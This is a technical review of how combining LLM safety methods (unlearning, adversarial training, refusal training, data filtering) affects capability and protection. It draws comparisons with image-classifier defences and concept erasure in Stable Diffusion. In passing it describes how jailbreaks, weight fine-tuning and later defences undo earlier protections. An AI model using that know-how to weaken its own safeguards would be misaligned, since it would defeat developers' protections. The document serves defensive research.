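# Capability costs of combining unlearning, adversarial training and other safety methods in one model

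## The methods, and how a capability loss is counted

Safety training changes a large language model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, so that the model gives less help with dangerous requests. Developers often want more than one kind of protection. For example, a developer who has removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model may also want it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This requires a second round of training on weights that the first round has already changed. Afterwards, the model may be worse at ordinary tasks and may have regained some of the hazardous knowledge.

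A *stack* is two or more safety methods applied to the same model, in sequence or in one training run. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that stacking can lead to "compounding performance degradation", but reports no measurement of it. Most experiments that measure it combined only two methods, in open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

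### What each method changes

Pretraining data filtering, the earliest method to be applied, removes documents on the hazardous topic from the corpus before pretraining. In pretraining, a model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology. Documents with fewer than two terms from a keyword list are kept, and a small text classifier is then run on the rest. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The developer in the example can't use this method without starting over, because the model already exists.

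Unlearning is further training, applied to a finished model, that aims to remove chosen knowledge or abilities and keep the rest. It usually needs a forget set, the text whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the text on which the model should behave as before. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Other methods change activations, the intermediate numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on forget data towards a random vector and holds those on retain data fixed. Circuit breaking makes the activations on harmful content orthogonal (at right angles) to what they were and preserves those on benign content.

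Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests for harmful knowledge, but does not remove that knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on sample answers that decline harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, compared with a reference copy of the model.

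Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model that a jailbreak can reach. The main argument for unlearning, made by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is that a jailbroken model cannot help with what it no longer knows. In practice, unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people with access to a model's weights have repeatedly undone both unlearning and safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps of further training. Because each method can fail in its own way, a developer has good reason to use several.

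Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well on inputs altered to make it fail. An inner loop searches for the alteration, and an outer loop trains the model to handle it. The alteration can be to the words of the prompt or to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings, and it is one of six defences that Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined in pairs in *Defenses at Odds*. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the model's internal activations instead of its input. The inner loop makes all of these methods require much more computation. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, ran four steps of search for every step of training when they used LAT.

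### Why the methods can cost capability

The weights that store hazardous facts in a language model also store harmless ones, so changes meant to remove the hazardous facts tend to remove some harmless ones too. When Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, which they would have preferred it to keep. Gradient ascent is even less selective, and Barez and colleagues note that it disrupts knowledge unrelated to the forget set.

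Training on narrow data has a cost even when it targets behaviour and leaves knowledge alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, explain one mechanism with a short piece of calculus. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss, the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of a loss on general tasks such as reasoning or coding. One step of safety training moves the weights by $-\eta g_s$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on general tasks then changes by

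$$-\eta \langle g_c, g_s \rangle .$$

The general loss also falls, and the model improves at both, if the two gradients point partly the same way, but it rises if they point partly in opposite directions. A data set of harmful requests and refusals contains little that would correct the drift. Sun and colleagues offer this as part of the explanation, and they also list the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity as contributors.

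The same formula gives a reason to doubt that the capability losses from two methods add up. The second method starts from the weights the first one produced, where both gradients may be quite different, so it could do more or less damage than it would have done to the original model.

Experiments show that training on a narrow target can change a model's behavior elsewhere. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training that removed a model's refusals on one topic. As the training went on, a Qwen model's responses on other topics drifted further from the original model's. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model on more ordinary safety data moved it further from its base model and lowered its reasoning scores.

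Filtering avoids the clash of gradients because the model never learns the unwanted material, but it also removes harmless text. For the main phase of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword list and discarded 8.42% of all documents, many of them benign. They still observed no loss on unrelated tests. A finer filter may remove less harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They found that filtering individual tokens suppressed the medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

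### The tests

Nearly every experiment on stacks measures general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. It has roughly 14,000 questions, according to the unlearning paper *ICCU* (2026), and guessing scores 25%. MMLU tests knowledge, so a model can lose other abilities without its score changing much.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual measure of whether unlearning has worked. Li and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge, because publishing questions on the hazardous material itself would have been risky. The version in common use has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A low score means successful unlearning, and random guessing would again score 25%. A model with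 a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to turn its knowledge into a working plan.

Together, the two tests show how precise an unlearning method is. Li and colleagues used a method named CUT, which steers activations in a direction computed from prompts that call the model a novice or an expert. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as the same method, although RMU uses a random vector instead. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and MMLU from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, an older unlearning method, did worse on both tests, lowering the biology score only to 59.5% but MMLU to 45.2%.

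WMDP has known flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so they also tested on a subset of 868 questions that excludes those other models could guess from the answer options alone. *SHRED* (2026), another unlearning paper, reports that only 46.1% of the correct answers in the cybersecurity part share even one longer word with the forget set that comes with the questions. A method can therefore erase everything in the forget set and leave the model able to answer many of the questions.

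For jailbreaks and other attacks, the measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output, so a lower rate is safer. The rate depends heavily on which attacks are tried and on who or what judges the answers. Meng and colleagues, for example, sent 404 harmful prompts to each model and had a separate judge model score the replies. They had kept only prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of their six starting models, so their rates can't be compared directly with rates from another set of attacks.

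### Counting the cost of two methods

The *safety tax*, or alignment tax, is the drop in general capability caused by safety training. Sun and colleagues define it as the score before safety training minus the score after, on the same set of general tests, so a positive number is a loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, counts a tax only if the score falls. The first definition also allows negative values, which makes it more useful for combined methods, because one method may restore some of the capability that another removed.

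The capability loss from a single method varies widely, so knowing only that safety training reduces capability is not enough for planning. *SafeSteer* (2026) compares several ways of making models refuse harmful requests. One of them, W-DOOR, cut the average general score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.61 to 34.04. The paper's own method lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.68 to 71.39.

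With two methods, A and B, there are more quantities to keep track of. The cost of A is the score of the untreated model minus the score of the model with A only, and the cost of B is the same with B only. The *marginal cost* of B after A is what the developer in the example will actually feel: the score with A only, minus the score with both. The *interaction* is whatever the separate costs fail to account for:

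$$\text{interaction} = \text{cost}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{cost}(A) - \text{cost}(B).$$

If the interaction is zero, the capability loss from combining the methods equals the sum of their separate losses. The combined loss is larger than that sum if the interaction is positive and smaller if it is negative. Adding B after A causes a further loss equal to B's loss alone plus the interaction.

Here are some invented MMLU scores, with unlearning as A and adversarial training as B.

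| Model (invented figures) | MMLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 60.0 | – |
| Unlearning only | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training only | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 55.0 | 5.0 |

The marginal loss from adversarial training is 58.5 − 55.0 = 3.5 points, and the interaction is 5.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 points. Separating these terms requires all four models. Without the third row, which a developer is least likely to have, the 3.5-point loss is still visible, but the developer cannot tell whether adversarial training always causes a loss of that size in this model or whether the earlier unlearning increased it. A gentler form of adversarial training might help in the first case, and a different unlearning method might help in the second. Without the second row, the developer knows the total loss and the loss from adversarial training alone, but cannot divide the remaining 3.0 points between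 unlearning and the interaction. Without the first row, the developer cannot compute the loss from either method alone.

Sun and colleagues happen to have trained such a set. They applied SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO to two instruction-tuned models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Their published scores give these losses, in points:

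| | Llama, MMLU | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of SFT | 1.07 | 10.16 | 1.50 | 7.03 |
| Cost of DPO | 4.86 | 26.06 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Cost of both | 2.07 | 24.03 | 1.36 | 12.39 |
| Marginal cost of DPO after SFT | 1.00 | 13.87 | −0.14 | 5.36 |
| Interaction | −3.86 | −12.19 | −0.21 | 4.25 |

On the Llama model, SFT followed by DPO caused a smaller loss than DPO alone. On the Qwen model, DPO alone appeared to cause almost no loss, but applying it after SFT lowered instruction following by more than five points. Both methods are forms of refusal training, so these figures don't measure the effects of unlearning. They do show that the interaction can change sign between two models of similar size under the same procedure, so testing only one would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

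A small interaction may be due to chance, because it is calculated from four scores, each with its own error. On 14,000 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from question sampling alone. If the four errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. They are partly shared, because the models answer the same questions, but chance differences between training runs add further error. The Qwen figure of −0.21 on MMLU is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

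The test's floor can also mislead. Suppose each of two methods alone lowered a model's score from 60% to 35%. Their separate losses would sum to 50 points, but if the two together reduced the model to guessing, at 25%, it would lose only 35. The interaction would be −15 points, which would make the combination look less harmful than expected even though the model could only guess.

Applying A and then B may not give the same model as applying B and then A, so a developer who can choose the order needs a fifth model to compare the two. The comparison is very expensive when one of the methods is data filtering, because the filtered and unfiltered models each need their own pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained both kinds at 6.9 billion parameters, so they could compare models with neither protection, with filtering alone, with circuit breaking alone, and with both.

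### Capability, protection and compute

When people say that combining safety methods "costs too much", they may mean that the model loses capability, that a protection becomes weaker or that the computing bill grows. These effects need separate measurements.

The tables above cover only capability, and a stack can keep its capability but still fail at its purpose. Meng and colleagues use the term *defence conflict* for a case in which a later defence achieves its own aim but weakens the protection an earlier one gave. The developer in the example would see a lower attack success rate but a WMDP score that was rising again, perhaps with no change in MMLU. In their experiments, MMLU stayed close to its starting level for most pairs of defences, including many in which the earlier protection had weakened. The four-model design can also detect these conflicts, provided the developer runs WMDP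 and the attacks on every model, not only on the finished stack.

The safety tax often includes the computation a method needs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, measures the tax by how complicated a method is to implement as well as by how much capability is lost. But a method that takes more effort can preserve more capability. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, and a version that removes the part of each update likely to harm general tasks took 2 hours 56 minutes. On the Qwen model, the slower version lost 1.3 points on IFEval, compared with 7.0 for plain SFT.

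## Combined defences in image classifiers

Researchers measured how much adversarial training reduces performance, and tried combining it with other protections, in image classifiers several years before they did so in language models. Each image has one correct label, so accuracy is easy to measure, and the networks can be small enough for one team to train over a thousand.

### Robustness and accuracy

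A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner loop searches for the alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and the outer loop trains the weights to minimise the resulting loss. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by altering the image in several small steps that raise the loss and moving it back within the limit after each step.

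"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easier task, accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.4 points. Very small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving every image the same label.

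*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which better training can't remove this loss of accuracy. Every example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each a noisy number with variance 1 whose mean is $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is tiny. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time if $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse the sign of the weak features' means, and their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift this small barely affects it.

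To score above 95%, a classifier has to follow the weak features in cases where they contradict the strong one. The attacker can produce the same contradiction in examples where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then get those wrong. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

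With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two accuracies is a property of the task.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that a developer can choose. They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average over the training images of

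$$L(f(x),y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),f(x')),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second grows when the output on an altered image $x'$ differs from the output on the original, and $1/\lambda$ sets how much this counts. On CIFAR-10 they obtained:

| $1/\lambda$ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
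| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At higher values, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a much smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raised accuracy under attack by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while going from 4 to 5 raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

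*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images of different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) gave this view some theoretical support in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They proved that, in two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity, the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible boundary, depending on how regular the best boundary is.

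These results concern which classifiers can exist, and the ones built in practice still fall well short. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the data set and the attack. No robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

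### Adversarial training and proof of ownership

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, asked what happens when a developer wants robustness and also wants to be able to prove that a stolen model or data set is theirs. They paired adversarial training with three ways of proving ownership:

- **Backdoor watermarking** trains the network to give chosen labels to 100 out-of-place images, such as traffic signs in a network for CIFAR-10. A suspect model that gives the same labels is probably a copy.
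- **Radioactive data** makes imperceptible changes to 10% of the training images. A network trained on them has a lower loss on the changed images than on the originals, and the difference serves as evidence.
- **Dataset inference** leaves the network alone. It tests statistically whether a suspect model treats the owner's training images differently from images it has not seen.

They trained each pair ten times on each of three data sets. The averages for CIFAR-10 were:

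| Protection | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Evidence of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 82% | – |
| Watermark | 82% | – | 97% of chosen labels |
| Watermark and adversarial training | 78% | 65% | 97% of chosen labels |
| Radioactive data | 85% | – | loss difference 0.202 |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | 81% | 81% | loss difference 0.003 |

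Radioactive data are training images marked so that a model trained on them can be identified. Szyller and Asokan required a difference of at least 0.01 as evidence of this training, and adversarial training destroyed that evidence. The marks resemble adversarial alterations, and adversarial training alters every training image, so the marked images no longer stand out.

The researchers expected adversarial training to interfere with the watermark, but the watermark survived and the model became less robust. Accuracy under attack fell by 17 points on CIFAR-10, and from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They suspect that the watermark images, which carry random labels, end up close to ordinary images inside the network, so an attacker can push ordinary images towards those wrong labels. Dataset inference worked alongside adversarial training, but it has a separate flaw.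 It wrongly identified a model trained on one half of CIFAR-10 as a stolen copy of a model trained on the other half.

Szyller and Asokan concluded that the protections did not conflict in accuracy, because each combined model stayed close to the models with a single protection. Compared with the unprotected network, the watermark and adversarial training together lowered accuracy by 14 points. Separately they lowered it by 10 and 4 points, so the interaction is zero. The interaction is also zero for radioactive data and adversarial training, whose separate losses were 7 and 4 points. (Later tables in the paper give the adversarially trained network's accuracy as 82%, the same as its accuracy under attack. This looks like an error, but if it is correct, both interactions are −6.) On Fashion-MNIST the interaction is +3 points for the watermark and −3 for radioactive data, and the accuracy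 of the model combining the watermark with adversarial training varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. These experiments give no sign that accuracy losses generally compound.

Attempts to repair the conflicts mostly failed. Training against a weaker attack removed the watermark conflict on Fashion-MNIST but left the network protected only against weaker attacks, and the conflict on CIFAR-10 remained. Applying adversarial training only to the ordinary images, and training on the watermark images separately, raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 69% but lowered the watermark's score from 97% to 90%. Marking more of the images reduced accuracy without helping radioactive data.

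Szyller and Asokan also combined the same watermark with differentially private training, which limits how much a network can learn from any one example. This time the watermark failed, dropping from 97% to 12% on CIFAR-10. Separate training worked better here, restoring the watermark to 67% on CIFAR-10 and almost fully on the two easier data sets, although Szyller and Asokan question whether the result still counts as private.

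### Predicting which defences will conflict

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so developers want to rule some out in advance. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) examined a simple rule from earlier work that two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages. For example, one might change the data before training, while the other changes the training objective or the finished model's inputs and outputs.

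The rule fails in two ways. A defence can undo one from an earlier stage, as adversarial training did to radioactive data. And two defences can share a stage without trouble: Duddu and colleagues put a model watermark and a data watermark into the same training set, and both worked. They proposed a test of their own, Def\Con, for a defence A followed by a defence B:

1. Do A and B act at the same stage? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
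2. Does B change the whole model or every training example? If so, predict a conflict, because B will probably override A. If B changes only a few examples or outputs, or nothing, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does A make use of a weakness in the model, as a watermark makes use of a backdoor? If not, predict that they are compatible. If so, go to step 4.
4. Does B protect against that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

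On eight pairs from earlier studies, the test was right about seven and the stage rule about four. Duddu and colleagues had used the earlier literature to refine the test, so their 30 new pairs are better evidence. They tried these on Fashion-MNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and counted a conflict if either protection became weaker on either data set. The test was right about 27 pairs, including all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 81%. The stage rule missed every conflict and scored 36%, below the 50% that always answering "compatible" would score. One of the three conflicts the test had missed disappeared when the researchers tuned the defences' settings, which raised the test's score to 86%.

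Duddu and colleagues pruned adversarially trained networks, removing parts to disable any backdoors. This combination was a missed conflict that tuning could not fix. On UTKFace, accuracy under attack fell from 37.4% to zero, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.3%, the same as in the unprotected network. Ordinary accuracy rose because pruning had removed the first defence, so anyone measuring capability alone would see only an improvement.

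The test can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. It predicts that a watermark will conflict with adversarial training because adversarial training suppresses backdoors. Szyller and Asokan did find a conflict in their experiments, but the model lost robustness while the watermark stayed intact. A developer who trusted the test's explanation would have checked the watermark instead of the robustness.

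Duddu and colleagues did not try ten pairs in which both defences act during training. The test predicts a conflict for all ten, but those predictions have not been checked. They successfully combined several sets of three defences, but every set included at least one that did not change the network's weights, such as a method for explaining its answers. The test does not predict losses of accuracy, and they describe predicting them as an open problem.

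### Which lessons apply to language models

The untried pairs are the ones most like a combination of safety methods in a language model. Steps 1 and 2 predict too many conflicts there. They would predict one between any two of unlearning, adversarial training and refusal training, in either order, because all three change the weights of an existing model, but Meng and colleagues found conflicts in only 57 of the 144 ordered pairs they tried in language models. Steps 3 and 4 are more promising, because they concern how a defence works rather than what kind of model it protects. Before adding adversarial training to an unlearned model, a developer can ask what the low WMDP score depends on and whether the new training is likely to change it. The watermark result is a reason to still measure both protections afterwards.

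The size of the accuracy loss is much less likely to carry over to language models. Researchers trained the classifiers on altered images throughout, and measured accuracy on the same task. A language model usually gets only brief adversarial training, after pretraining and on harmful requests, while MMLU tests general knowledge. Tsipras and colleagues' argument requires that the attacker can corrupt the features that make the model accurate. None of these studies showed that jailbreaks exploit the features a model needs to answer a chemistry question. Text also has no natural counterpart to the limit on pixel changes, since an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt.

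Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks coped better with adversarial training, which suggests that a large language model might lose less capability. Szyller and Asokan, however, doubt that larger networks would resolve the conflicts between protections, since their small networks had already fitted the training data well, but they did not test any.

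## Adversarial training added to concept removal in an image generator

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, combined unlearning with adversarial training in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from text prompts. Unlike the classifier experiments, theirs tried to remove knowledge from a network. Their main test was to remove nudity. They measured image quality and resistance to attack after each change to the method, so the results show which changes did damage and which repaired it.

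### Erasing a concept under attack

Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network, the UNet, uses those numbers to turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the UNet estimates the noise in the unfinished image, and the program removes some of it.

Zhang and colleagues started from an unlearning method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which changes these estimates. Let $\epsilon_0(x|c)$ be the original model's noise estimate for an unfinished image $x$ and a prompt $c$, let $\epsilon_0(x|\varnothing)$ be its estimate with an empty prompt, and let $c_e$ be the concept to erase. The difference between $\epsilon_0(x|c_e)$ and $\epsilon_0(x|\varnothing)$ is the effect of the word "nudity" on the image. ESD trains a copy of the model, with estimates $\epsilon_\theta$, to minimise

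$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(x|c_e)-\big[\epsilon_0(x|\varnothing)-\eta\,(\epsilon_0(x|c_e)-\epsilon_0(x|\varnothing))\big]\Big\|^2 .$$

At $\eta=1$, the value used in most of these experiments, the word steers the image away from nudity as strongly as it previously steered the image towards it. The loss has no term to preserve the model's response to other prompts.

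An attacker can often bring the concept back by making small changes to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore put an attacker inside the training, which gives a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x|c')-\epsilon_0(x|c_e)\big\|^2 .$$

The inner level searches for an altered prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model estimate the same noise as the original model did for "nudity". The outer level then erases that prompt too. The attacker and the defender each have their own loss, whereas they share one in Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training. The full method, AdvUnlearn, runs for 1,000 iterations with 30 attack steps in each.

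The test used a different attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for five tokens that bring the nudity back when placed in front of a given prompt. An image classifier is then used to check whether the attack succeeded.

The measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

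$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 images, using captions of everyday photographs as prompts. FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, so they also reported the CLIP score, which does and is better when higher.

### Quality and protection at each step

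| Method | Part trained | Adversarial training | Retain term | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | no | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | yes | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | yes | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | no | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | yes | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

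Erasing the concept raised FID by 1.48 points and left the model easy to attack. Adversarial training then lowered the attack success rate by 30 percentage points but raised FID by another 8.30, more than five times the increase from erasing.

The retain term was a repair for this loss of quality. It adds a penalty to the outer level,

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x|\tilde c)-\epsilon_0(x|\tilde c)\big\|^2 ,$$

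where $\tilde c$ is one of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. The penalty grows as the model's estimates for these prompts move away from the original model's. It brought FID down to 19.88, but attack success went back up by 21 of the 30 points.

Some of the protection had probably come from the damage to image quality, because a model that draws everything badly can't draw nudity well. In the table, ESD on the text encoder has the lowest attack success and by far the worst images. EraseDiff, another unlearning method that Zhang and colleagues tested, reduced attack success to 2.11% with an FID of 233.31, and produced similar images whatever the prompt. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same effect in a later method. Without the term that preserves other concepts, attack success fell to zero, but the model could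 no longer produce coherent images.

Damage does not explain all of the protection, however. With the retain term in place, training the text encoder instead of the UNet gave lower attack success and a slightly better FID. Zhang and colleagues tried this mainly because a text encoder trained in one image generator might also work in others. The text encoder also has fewer parameters than the UNet, and earlier research had found that it controls much of an image's content. They had to train many of its layers to protect against nudity, but only the first layer for artistic styles and objects.

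FID understates what this version lost. The CLIP score was 0.311 for the original model, 0.302 after ESD on the UNet, and 0.290 after AdvUnlearn on the text encoder. The images still looked like photographs, but they matched their prompts less well.

The weight $\gamma$ works much like the setting in TRADES. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but attack success also rose, from 13.18% to 36.63%. The choice of retain prompts mattered even more. The best set used object names from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a language model removed any prompts that might lead to nudity. Attack success was 21.13% with that filter and 38.03% without it. With unfiltered names from ImageNet, another image collection, it was 51.41%. FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34 throughout, so a developer who checked only image quality would not have noticed how much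 protection varied between retain sets.

With 30 attack steps, most of the computation goes into the attack. Each training iteration took 78.57 seconds on one graphics card with 30 steps and 12.13 seconds with one, which implies about 2.3 seconds per attack step and 10 seconds for everything else. Removing one concept takes about 22 hours with 30 steps and a little over three hours with one. Shortening the training attack to one step raised attack success from 21.13% to 28.87% and FID from 19.34 to 19.92.

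A developer can reuse the finished text encoder in related models, with mixed results. It lowered attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion v1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a less similar model, where it also raised FID by 4.4 points.

### The missing models

In these experiments, the loss from adding adversarial training depended heavily on the retain term and on which part of the model was trained. The experiments don't isolate the loss from adversarial training itself once a retain term is in place, because Zhang and colleagues report no model, for either part, with erasing and the retain term but no adversarial training. On the text encoder, FID improved from 59.10 with plain ESD to 19.34 with AdvUnlearn, but AdvUnlearn adds both the retain term and the attacker, so the retain term may account for the whole improvement.

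The same problem affects the results on other concepts. AdvUnlearn had a lower (better) FID than plain ESD when erasing Van Gogh's style (16.96 versus 18.71) and churches (18.06 versus 20.95). Adversarial training did not necessarily cause the difference, because the ESD models had no retain term and were trained on the UNet.

The interaction between erasing and adversarial training is also unknown, because no model had adversarial training alone. It could account for none or all of the 8.30 points that adversarial training added on the UNet, and it could also be negative or larger than 8.30 points.

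Adversarial training alone has no clear meaning in this design, because the attacker's only goal is to bring back an erased concept. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent, text encoders trained against altered text without erasing anything. In image generators, these encoders improved the quality of images from altered prompts. The attacks and training goal were different, so the results can't supply the missing figure.

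### Robust erasure in 2025 and 2026

On the same base model, newer methods resist more kinds of attack with little or no extra loss in image quality, as measured by FID, and some of the best use no adversarial training.

In the original tests, AdvUnlearn was much weaker against an attack called CCE, which succeeded 39.44% of the time. CCE learns a new embedding for the concept from sample images instead of searching for words. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, blame using adversarial training as the only defence, since the model has to keep producing good ordinary images while it defends against a growing set of prompts. STEREO uses adversarial training only to collect prompts that bring the concept back. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using all those prompts along with a harmless "anchor" concept to limit the damage.

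STEREO resists attacks through text well, but the concept is still in the model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tested several erased models with six text attacks and with TINA+, an attack that uses no text and searches for a starting noise that leads to the unwanted image. Their results for nudity include:

| Method | Highest success of six text attacks | TINA+ success | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
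|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| VisualErase | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

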